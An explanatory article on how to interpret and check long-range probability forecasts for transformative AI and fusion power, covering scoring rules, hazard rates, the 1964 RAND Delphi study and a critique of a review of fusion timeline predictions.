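# Probability estimates for transformative AI and fusion power within fifty years

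## What a fifty-year probability means and how it can be checked

Fusion power is electricity generated from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join together, as they do in the sun. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. People have worked towards both since the middle of the twentieth century and have been predicting their arrival for about as long. Some predictions name a year, while others give a probability for a span of years, such as a 10% chance of a fusion power station within fifty years. Such a probability needs careful interpretation because the first fusion power station can open at most once, and nobody can repeat the next fifty years to count how often it opens.

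### A price for a bet

The most familiar meaning of probability is frequency. A coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of its tosses come up heads. This meaning doesn't work for one-off events, since even a fair coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the problem of the single case and finds it in elections, wars and the early history of the universe. A forecaster can still use the frequency in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting figure. But someone has to choose the class, and even a badly chosen one yields a frequency.

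The usual reading of "10% within fifty years" is therefore a degree of belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price in dollars at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. A forecaster at 10% considers ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the power station opens in time. Someone who would buy at ten cents but sell only for thirty or more has a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

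Real bets of this kind are problematic because the ticket takes fifty years to pay and a dollar may be worth something different in the world where the ticket wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. A ticket on transformative AI has a milder version of the second problem, since the event would remake the economy in which the winner spends the money. Philosophers avoid most of these problems by asking only what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anybody bets. The prize must also be finely divisible, because if it splits into only a hundred parts, no price can express a belief of 0.4%.

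### Beliefs that have to fit together

Two forecasters can look at the same evidence and arrive at 10% and 30% without either making a logical mistake, but each forecaster's own estimates must be consistent. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a demonstration plant within fifty years (the first fusion plant to deliver electricity to a grid, whatever its cost) and a 15% chance to a commercial plant (one that investors build because its electricity can sell at a profit). These estimates are inconsistent. Any plant that sells electricity to the grid also delivers it, so a commercial plant cannot be more likely than a demonstration plant.

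An opponent can profit from the slip. The opponent sells the forecaster a one-dollar ticket on the commercial plant for 15 cents and buys from the forecaster a one-dollar ticket on the demonstration plant for 10 cents, which leaves the forecaster 5 cents down. The loss stays at 5 cents if no plant opens, because both tickets are worthless, or if both kinds open, because the forecaster collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. If only a demonstration plant opens, the forecaster owes a further dollar and loses $1.05 in total.

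Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call beliefs that don't allow one coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result: betting odds that break the rules of probability always allow a Dutch book, and odds that follow them do not, given some restrictions on the bets. One weakness of the argument is that a forecaster with incoherent beliefs may not lose money, because they can decline to bet or happen to meet an opponent who takes the wrong side. The guaranteed loss is more useful as a sign that the beliefs are inconsistent. It shows that 10% and 15% cannot both be right, without anyone having to wait to see what gets built.

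Coherence is also a weak test, because a person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent with one another and still seem crazy to everyone else.

### Which event?

In July 2020, Mati_Roy (2020), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked its forecasters *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* Their combined answer came to be March 2024. On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, for the first time got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put into the target. Eleven days later, Metaculus closed the question with the result "Ambiguous".

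"Ignition" has more than one meaning. In one sense, fuel ignites when its hot centre heats itself and the burn starts to spread. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) dates this to a shot at the same laboratory in August 2021. The US National Academies define ignition as a fusion yield greater than the laser energy, which first happened in December 2022. These dates are sixteen months apart, so a forecast with a deadline between them could be right or wrong depending on the definition.

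Fusion researchers avoid some of this by speaking of energy gain, written Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. That only moves the question to which input counts. The earlier survey by Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, separates several versions:

- Fuel gain divides the fusion power by the power that the fuel absorbs.
- Scientific gain divides it by all the heating power applied from outside, whether or not the fuel absorbs it.
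- Wall-plug gain divides it by the electricity that the machine draws from the grid.
- Engineering gain belongs to a working power station, and divides the electricity sent to the grid by the electricity that the plant feeds back to itself.

The gaps between these are large. The National Ignition Facility's scientific gain was 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. If a laser turns 1% of its electricity into light (a round figure for illustration), a scientific gain of 4.13 is a wall-plug gain of about 0.04, comparing heat out with electricity in, before any losses in turning the heat into power. Wurzel and Hsu think practical fusion energy probably needs a scientific gain of 20 or more in machines that hold the fuel with magnets, and 100 or more in machines that compress it with lasers. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that only one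 machine in the world had passed a gain of 1 as of August 2026. Shankland wrote it for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own machine, SPARC, to be the second.

The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) describes a pilot plant that would produce net electricity and test the technology, but would not be meant to show that fusion is profitable. The first commercial plant would follow it. The National Academies wanted the pilot plant running between 2035 and 2040, so even on that schedule, a forecast of "fusion power by 2040" could come true for the pilot plant but not for a commercial one. At one point, Metaculus forecasters' median dates were 2043 for a wall-plug gain of 1, 2046 for a private fusion company's first profitable year, and 2051 for fusion supplying 0.1% of the world's primary energy. A fusion company could have a profitable year without selling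 any power, for example by selling magnets.

Definitions of advanced AI vary at least as much. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Definitions differ on whether it must also be as fast and as cheap as a person, and on whether physical work counts. A system that matched a good engineer but cost a thousand times the engineer's salary would count as AGI under only some of these definitions.

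Transformative AI is defined more by its effects than by its abilities. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. To make that easier to forecast, Karnofsky concentrated on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Other writers use an economic marker, such as a world economy that grows by more than 30% a year. Such automation and such growth could arrive years apart, and not every forecasting method can distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to one such method, lists among the method's weaknesses that small changes in the definition of AGI hardly affect the answer.

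### From one year to fifty

With the event fixed, the next thing to fix is the span of time. An annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. To get from yearly chances to a chance over many years, one multiplies together the chances that the event does *not* happen in each year, and subtracts the result from one. If the hazard h is the same every year for n years, the cumulative chance is

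1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the hazard is 1% a year, the chance that the technology has not arrived within fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the cumulative chance that it has arrived is about 39%. Adding 1% fifty times would give 50%, which is too high because each year's 1% applies only if the technology has not already arrived.

The same formula can convert a fifty-year probability into an annual hazard. A 10% chance over fifty years corresponds to a hazard of 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.21% a year. Dividing 10% by fifty gives 0.20%, which is close enough, but division is badly wrong for large probabilities. A 90% chance over fifty years corresponds to 4.5% a year, while division gives 1.8%.

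| Chance within 50 years | Constant annual hazard | Chance within the first 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.02% | about 34,600 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | about 3,450 |
| 10% | 0.21% | 2.1% | about 330 |
| 39% | 1% | 9.6% | 69 |
| 50% | 1.4% | 13% | 50 |
| 90% | 4.5% | 37% | 15 |

The last column shows the limits of assuming a constant hazard. Hardly anybody who gives a technology a 0.1% chance of arriving within fifty years also believes it has even odds of arriving within 34,600 years. The assumption is convenient for converting numbers, but real opinions seldom imply a constant hazard. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Treating the first figure as exactly 10% gives a hazard of 0.7% a year up to 2036, 2.4% a year from then to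 2060, and 1.0% a year for the rest of the century. The rise fits a view that the technology is getting closer. The later fall also makes sense, because if transformative AI still doesn't exist in 2060, the problem was probably harder than it looked.

An estimate of "10% within fifty years" is compatible with a 0.21% chance every year, and equally with no chance for thirty years and then about a 0.5% chance a year for twenty. Somebody deciding what to do in the next decade would want to know which of these the estimate means.

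### Grading a forecaster

Weather forecasters faced the problem of scoring probabilities early, and they had the advantage of a new outcome every day. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast chance was under 20%, and only half of the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since higher probabilities did go with more rain, but the forecasters were much too confident when they gave high probabilities.

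Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A scoring rule, a formula that grades each probability once the outcome is known, addresses this by giving better scores to forecasts that are closer to 0% or 100% and turn out right.

The Brier score, in the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use for yes-or-no events, is

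(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Brier originally added the same square for the "no rain" side, so the old scores are twice as large. On that older scale ten sample forecasts scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill beyond knowing this, who answered 30% every time, would have scored 0.42.

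The logarithmic score is

−log(probability given to what actually happened)

and lower is again better. With natural logarithms, the forecaster at 10% scores −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if the event does not happen, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, if it does. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% and states 10% expects a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating either 0% or 20% instead would give a worse expected score of 0.10.

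The Brier and logarithmic scores differ greatly for small probabilities. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would have an infinitely bad logarithmic score. If the event does not happen, the first two forecasters score nearly the same under both rules, and it takes a great many questions to tell them apart.

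### Checks that do not wait for the outcome

None of this helps much with a forecast about 2076. The outcome won't be known until then, after anyone who had to act on the number has done so. Even then there will be only one outcome to score, and measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If no commercial fusion plant has opened, a forecaster who said 10% will have a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 30% will have 0.09, but the difference could easily be luck.

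Critics can look for contradictions today. The estimates for the demonstration plant and the commercial plant were one example. Another is a forecaster who gives a higher probability for an event by 2060 than by 2100, which is easy to miss when the two numbers come from separate questions.

Readers can also check the arithmetic. Many long-range estimates multiply conditional probabilities, each being the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, Karnofsky gave about two-thirds to transformative AI this century, at least a half to a world no longer run by humans as we know them if that happened, and at least a half again to a stable galaxy-wide civilisation after that. Multiplying 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 gives about 17%, which is roughly consistent with the 15–30% that Karnofsky attached to this being the "most important century" in some sense, though near the bottom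 of that range. This check doesn't show whether one half was a sensible input.

Shorter-term forecasts provide some evidence because they can be checked against events. A person with a view on fusion power in 2076 ought to have a view on whether and when SPARC will pass a scientific gain of 1, which will be known much sooner. The results of a series of such forecasts show how well the person understands the field. They are weaker evidence about the fifty-year probability itself, since someone who is excellent at predicting the next experiment could still misjudge what utilities will buy in the 2060s.

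Lastly, old forecasts whose dates have passed come closest to a direct test of long-range prediction, though different people made them with different methods, and people may mostly remember the ones that failed amusingly. For example, Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy review which found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, contrary to the common story that AI researchers have always promised it within a couple of decades. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software.

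### When the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters

The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance matters when a lot is at stake, even though both mean "almost certainly not" in conversation. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an event would cause a loss of $1 trillion at some point in the next fifty years, and a $5 billion programme would prevent the whole loss (ignoring interest). If the event has a 1% chance, the programme saves an expected $10 billion, twice its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves an expected $1 billion and isn't worth the money.

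The expected saving is proportional to the probability, so a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten makes the programme look ten times better or worse than it is. Between 0.1% and 1%, that error is only 0.9 percentage points. Taking 0.9 points off a forecast of 50% would cut the expected saving from $500 billion to $491 billion, which would not change anyone's decision. Anyone who uses a very small probability to argue for doing nothing therefore needs to have its size about right, but scores and track records are worst at checking the size of very small probabilities.

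By late 2026, many forecasters no longer consider transformative AI within fifty years improbable, and instead debate how soon it will arrive. Opinion on fusion depends on the milestone. One laboratory has already exceeded a scientific gain of 1, but a plant that covers its costs by selling electricity could be decades away or might never be built.

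## The 1964 RAND panel that dated both fusion power and a machine scoring 150 on IQ tests

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force, made one of the first systematic attempts to date both fusion power and highly intelligent machines. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a survey of experts on developments up to fifty years ahead. The experts' median dates were 1986 for controlled fusion power and 1990 for a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests.

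### How the panels arrived at a date

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The respondents formed six panels, which covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

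The study questioned its panels using the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to collect expert opinion without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, receives a summary of the group's answers, and then answers again. Experts who disagree with the majority give their reasons, which the organisers pass on anonymously in the next round. The method is meant to let experts learn from one another without deferring to the most senior or eloquent among them. The study ran four rounds about two months apart and received an average of 14.5 replies per panel in each round.

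The science panel began by naming inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, which produced a list of 49. In the second round, each expert spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods, starting in 1965 and including one for dates after 2013. Gordon and Helmer turned each answer into a 50% year, the year by which that expert thought the invention as likely as not to exist. Suppose an expert put 20% on the years up to 1978, 30% on 1979 to 1986, and the other 50% on later dates or never. The running total reaches 50% at the end of 1986, so 1986 is this expert's 50% year. In later rounds, the experts named their 50% and 90% years directly.

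The published results give the median and quartiles of the experts' 50% years. Reliable weather forecasts, for instance, had a second-round median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the experts had a 50% year before 1972 and another quarter had one after 1988. The gap between the quartiles therefore measures how much the experts disagreed, not how unsure each expert was.

### 1986 for fusion, 1990 for the machine

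The fusion item read only "Controlled thermo-nuclear power", with quartiles of 1980 and 2000. Other items on the list mention cost, such as "economically useful" desalination, so the panel may not have been thinking of a plant that pays its way. Even so, the forecast failed on any reading that involves supplying power. The first experiment to pass a scientific gain of 1 came in December 2022, 36 years after the median date, and no fusion plant had delivered electricity to a grid by late 2026. (Later forecasters kept moving the date back.)

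The automation panel first considered a much vaguer item about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of its answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced that item with one about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. Some experts expected the machine within twenty years because they thought researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition.

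They hadn't, and in 1990 no machine came close to scoring 150 on an IQ test. A few programs could solve one type of puzzle found in these tests, such as geometric analogies, but none could read and answer a whole test. Leading AI models in late 2026 can read such questions, including diagrams, and can solve much harder reasoning problems. By the panel's definition the event has happened, probably in the mid-2020s. The exact year is hard to name, partly because most tests don't measure scores above 150 well. Only about one person in 2,300 scores that high on the usual modern scale, which is too few to calibrate most tests. Many of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

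The machine therefore took about sixty years instead of 26. Fusion power has already taken 62 years instead of 22.

### Disagreement and confidence about distant dates

The experts disagreed more about distant events. For events with a median date up to about 2020, Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the wait for the event. The median lay about a third of the way from the lower quartile to the upper. An event with a median of 2000, then 36 years away, would typically have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024.

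Fusion fits this pattern almost exactly, since the same rule gives quartiles of 1979 and 2001. For the IQ machine, the rule gives 1981 and 2007, which are 26 years apart, but the panel's quartiles were only 16 years apart. The experts agreed unusually closely about the machine, but they were wrong by more than three decades.

The panel's 90% years are more revealing than its medians, because an event has an even chance of happening after its median year but should seldom happen after its 90% year. Gordon and Helmer found that the 90% year was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. Applying that ratio to the two medians gives rough 90% years of 2004 for fusion and 2011 for the machine, and neither had arrived by then.

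With a constant annual hazard, reaching a 90% probability takes about 3.3 times as long as reaching 50% (the ratio is ln 10 / ln 2). That would put the 90% years much later, at about 2037 for fusion and 2050 for the machine.

| | Controlled fusion power | Machine scoring above 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Median 50% year | 1986 | 1990 |
| Quartiles | 1980 and 2000 | 1984 and 2000 |
| 90% year, using the panels' typical ratio | about 2004 | about 2011 |
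| 90% year, if the hazard were constant | about 2037 | about 2050 |
| What happened | not yet | probably mid-2020s |

If the experts had given the same medians but assumed a constant hazard, neither forecast would look badly wrong today. They evidently believed that the chance of success would rise steeply as research went on. That is reasonable for a technology under development, but it left very little probability for the problem being much harder than it looked.

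### The chance of another major war

The panel on war gave probabilities for two different periods, which allows a quick check of whether they fit together. In the report's summary, the median chance of another major war is 10% within ten years and 25% within 25 years. A 10% chance over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.05% a year, and over 25 years that becomes

1 − 0.9^2.5 ≈ 23%

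So 25% is close to what a constant hazard would give, but it implies that the hazard rises slightly after the first decade, to about 1.2% a year.

Later in the same report, however, the 25-year median is 20%, which implies that the annual risk falls after the first decade, to about 0.8%. Both 25-year figures are consistent with the ten-year median of 10%, but they imply opposite trends in the risk. The panel answered twice, in June 1963 and January 1964, and its estimates were lower the second time, although the ten-year median stayed at 10%. The discrepancy may have arisen because the summary used an older 25-year figure. A sketch of the world in 1984 gives an 80–85% chance of no such war by then, which fits the 20% figure better. No major war between the great powers broke out in those 25 years, but that is little evidence for one figure over the other.

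The same panel also shows that a group's median can change much more than its members' individual estimates. When the experts imagined governments vigorously pursuing the peace measures they favoured, the median ten-year probability fell by 75%, but the typical expert cut their own probability by only 25%.

### Agreement under pressure

When the organisers repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically ended at about five-eighths of its original size. The experts may have been learning from one another's reasons, but Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, called the method's result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". An expert who hears that most colleagues expect fusion by the 1980s may move towards that date without having seen any new evidence. The RAND questionnaires added to the pressure by asking people to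 justify an answer only if it fell outside the majority's range.

Sackman also criticized vague questions and snap judgements on complex issues, and cited evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. Sackman's main objection was that nobody had independently checked the accuracy of Delphi forecasts. Sackman recommended that governments and companies drop the conventional method until someone had validated it. The critique drew on about 150 of several hundred Delphi studies, and Sackman acknowledged not having proved that most of their results were wrong.

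Gordon and Helmer had anticipated some of this. They accepted that feedback exerts social pressure, but considered it milder than the pressure of a meeting, where a good speaker or a famous name can sway the group. An expert with an unusual view could also defend it, and in principle the others would reject it only if the defence failed. They conceded that in practice they hadn't pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons or given the rest of the panel enough opportunity to criticise those reasons. They did not claim that the predictions were reliable, only that planners would otherwise rely on unexamined guesses.

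A later defence, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, proposed judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. Replacing "most significant intelligence on earth" with a test score removed a lot of avoidable confusion, but the panel's answers captured the genuine uncertainty poorly. The third-round quartiles, 1985 and 2025, just about included the mid-2020s, when machines probably reached the standard. After one more round of feedback, the final quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000, which excluded those years.

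This is some support for Sackman, but not proof. The wording also changed between those two rounds, making the machine's task sound easier. The group of respondents changed too. Only 15% of the automation panel's participants answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one. A range can narrow because people with unusual opinions stop replying, even if nobody gives in to the majority.

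### How other old forecasts turned out

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), credits the 1964 experts with predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation, and counts the control of gravity among their failures. A list of examples can't show how often the experts were right, because that requires grading a whole set of forecasts by the same rule.

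Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including the RAND study. A forecast with a single date succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of that date. For the RAND medians, this means roughly 1979 to 1993 for fusion and 1982 to 1998 for the IQ machine, so both fail. Overall, forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion, and every method did better than uninformed guessing. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten, but the 30% rule gave them more room for error. The window is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a thirty-year one.

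The best-known list of this period comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the forecasts. They judged about 45% accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

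Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser found a good reason to think they meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive, though this isn't certain. Kahn and Wiener also published a second list of "less likely" innovations, at odds that allowed for probabilities as high as 83%, so they must have thought the items on the first list were more likely than that. If they would have given every item 90%, and 45% came true, their average Brier score was about 0.45. Answering 50% for every item would have earned a better score of 0.25.

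Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s publications, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.76. They also cite an earlier grading by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded.

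Much of this difference probably comes from the grading rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country, even if only as a tested prototype, and gave partial credit. They also left out forecasts too vague to grade, and did not count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted. A forecast of fusion power by 1986 would have failed under either set of rules.

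The two gradings do agree that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti gave an average of 0.87 to forecasts about information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, but only 0.65 to forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles, a statistically significant difference. They report that in Albright's study about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against less than half in all other fields.

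Albright suggested this was because computing and communication were already following steady trends in 1967, with rising capability and falling costs, which forecasters could extend. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons were far from obvious. Forecasts on these subjects can still fail. When the blogger Luu regraded well-known futurists, Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on extending exponential trends, scored only 7%.

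The RAND forecasts fit the pattern only loosely. The machine scoring 150, an information technology, did arrive before fusion power, a physical one, but it was more than thirty years late. A forecaster in 1964 could have extended the falling cost of computing to 1990, but could not have known how much computing a score of 150 would take.

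## The record of fusion being so many years away

The RAND panel's median date for fusion power, 1986, was 22 years away when the panel gave it. Researchers have offered many dates since then, and a well-known joke about their record is that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Nobody seems to know who first made the joke, and a reporter for Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* looked for its origin in 2026 but couldn't find it.

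The number of years in the joke varies. Wilson Quarterly's *On Fire for Fusion* gave it as twenty in 1996, and other writers have used forty or fifty. Turchi, after sixty years in plasma physics, offered a gloomier version in *Fusion power's future* (2022), in which the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on.

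These versions differ in how fast the expected date moves later. If the wait stays at thirty years, the date moves ten years later every decade. In Turchi's version, it moves twenty years later every decade. If the wait shrinks by less than a year each year, the date still moves later.

### A forecast from 1968

In February 1968, *Science News* reported a forecast by the fusion researcher David Rose. He thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. The headline was "Power within 30 years".

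Rose's forecast period ended in 2003, even with the longest delays Rose mentioned, and the forecast still fails with the 30% margin that Mullins allowed. It is harder to say how wrong Rose was, because "could" and "might" don't specify a probability. Someone who gave fusion power a 20% chance by 2003 could have used the same words as someone who gave it 90%.

In 2018, Temming revisited the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* and reported that optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040. Over half a century, the wait had gone from about 30 years to at least 22, while the expected date had slipped from about 1998 to 2040, or more than eight years per decade.

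### What 45 publications said

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected published forecasts of fusion's arrival in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They searched three databases of academic literature for phrases such as "years away" and kept 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded how many years away each writer said fusion was, using the midpoint if the writer gave a range. They then sorted the figures into waits for a demonstration plant and waits for a commercial plant, judging from context where the writer hadn't specified. Some publications contained more than one figure, so the table has 23 for demonstration plants and 26 for commercial ones.

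Takeda and colleagues plotted the predicted waits against the year of publication and fitted both straight lines and curves. They concluded that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, 27.8 years away ten years ago, and 17.8 years away now. They called the joke "proven wrong, technically speaking" and wrote that progress was accelerating. All four figures come from the curve for demonstration plants, although they refer only to "fusion" in their conclusion.

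Adding each wait to its year gives the date that the curve implies:

| Year | Years away | Implied date | Years away, using the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | −7.8 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.0 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.4 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | −9.6 |

The expected date of the first fusion plant slipped by more than 28 years between 1992 and 2012, then did not change over the next ten years. That is an improvement, but the plant was no closer in 2022 than people would have expected in 2012.

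The straight lines show the same pattern less dramatically. The predicted wait for a demonstration plant fell by 2.5 years per decade, and the wait for a commercial plant fell by 4.3. Takeda and colleagues presented this as progress, but it also means that the expected date slipped by 7.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 5.7 for a commercial plant.

### Where the review goes wrong

One sentence of the review swaps the two slopes, giving the steeper one, −0.4319, for first power generation and the shallower one, −0.2521, for commercialisation. The next sentence and the table of results list them correctly.

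More seriously, neither straight line is statistically significant. If there were no trend, scatter this large would produce a line at least as steep about 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% for commercial ones. The curves are significant by the usual test, but that test assumes that publications are independent, and people who write about fusion often repeat one another's numbers.

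The last column of the table above shows another problem. The review prints the demonstration curve as

wait = −189,800 + 189.2 × year − 0.04715 × year²

Putting 2022 into this formula gives a wait of −9.6 years, as if the plant had opened in 2012. The formula's terms are very large and almost cancel, so small rounding errors in the coefficients greatly change the result. The printed 189.2 could stand for anything from 189.15 to 189.25, and an error of 0.05 multiplied by a year of about 2,000 shifts the wait by about 100 years. Refitting the curve to the 23 figures in the review's table gives 19.3, 28.3, 27.8 and 17.8, so the headline numbers follow from the data.

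The data may not support the number for 1992, 19.3, because only one of the 23 figures predates 2000. That figure comes from a 1989 report with the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", which may describe what people used to think. Refitting without it gives 17.9 for 1992, close to 19.3, even though all the remaining figures date from 2000 or later.

This happens because the curve is a parabola, symmetrical about its peak in 2006, so the wait falls equally on either side of that year. The 19.3 years for 1992 is close to the value for 2021 because the two years are about equally far from the peak. Extended back to 1981, the curve gives a wait of zero years.

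About eleven of the 26 commercial forecasts are really versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Takeda and colleagues defend including them by arguing that writers can choose which number to quote, so the choice reflects their own opinion. But one of these entries is a 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, and the review counts it as a forecast of fifty years. The number in these jokes is fifty from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018 to 2020, so part of the fall in the commercial curve comes from a change in the wording of the joke.

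The demonstration set has fewer jokes, but one is a 2021 remark that a working reactor is "always just 30 years away." Another entry gives the date for a burning plasma, an experimental result that doesn't require a power plant. A third describes a company that hoped to sell reactors in the early 2030s, but the table lists the wait from 2021 as 19 years, which would be 2040.

The review took three of its figures from *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean 2004) and lost much of what the paper said. Dean wrote that an advisory panel in 1990 had recommended 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, assuming budgets that never came. The review records this as an expectation that the plant was 20 years away in 2005. Dean also mentioned once that "some believe" commercial fusion is another fifty years away. The review counts that remark twice, once as 50 years and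 once as 70, by adding it to the other 20. Dean described US policy as having no timetable for fusion.

A simpler calculation compares medians without using the curve. The five demonstration figures from 2004 to 2006 have a median wait of 30 years and a median date of 2035. The eleven from 2020 to 2022 have a median wait of 19 years and a median date of 2040. Removing the doubtful entries barely changes either date. Contrary to the joke, writers on fusion around 2021 did expect a shorter wait than their predecessors, but their median date was still about five years later than the mid-2000s median.

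The review measures published opinion, so none of this tests whether 2040 is a good forecast. Takeda and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not make the search systematic. Takeda co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion company, which is a reason to check an optimistic reading, but the data are public and the main numbers can be reproduced.

### The 1976 plan and its budgets

Many fusion researchers think the joke is unfair for a different reason. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan argues that the early dates assumed money that governments then didn't provide, leaving funding at a "sub-critical level". The main evidence is the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran the US government's fusion research at the time. The plan set out five paths, called Logics, each with its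 own level of funding and date for a demonstration plant.

| Path | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | perhaps never | no total given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

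Path V costs the most because it includes nearly twice as much construction as Path IV. Among the other paths with a total, going slower would not have saved money overall, because laboratories cost money to run for every extra year. Path II, for example, costs more than Path III and delivers the plant seven years later. A slower path does reduce the cost in any one year, and Congress votes on budgets one year at a time.

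In 1980 Congress adopted the goal of a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. According to Dean, who had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, the law called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but nobody implemented it. The sense of an energy crisis was fading, and fusion budgets fell.

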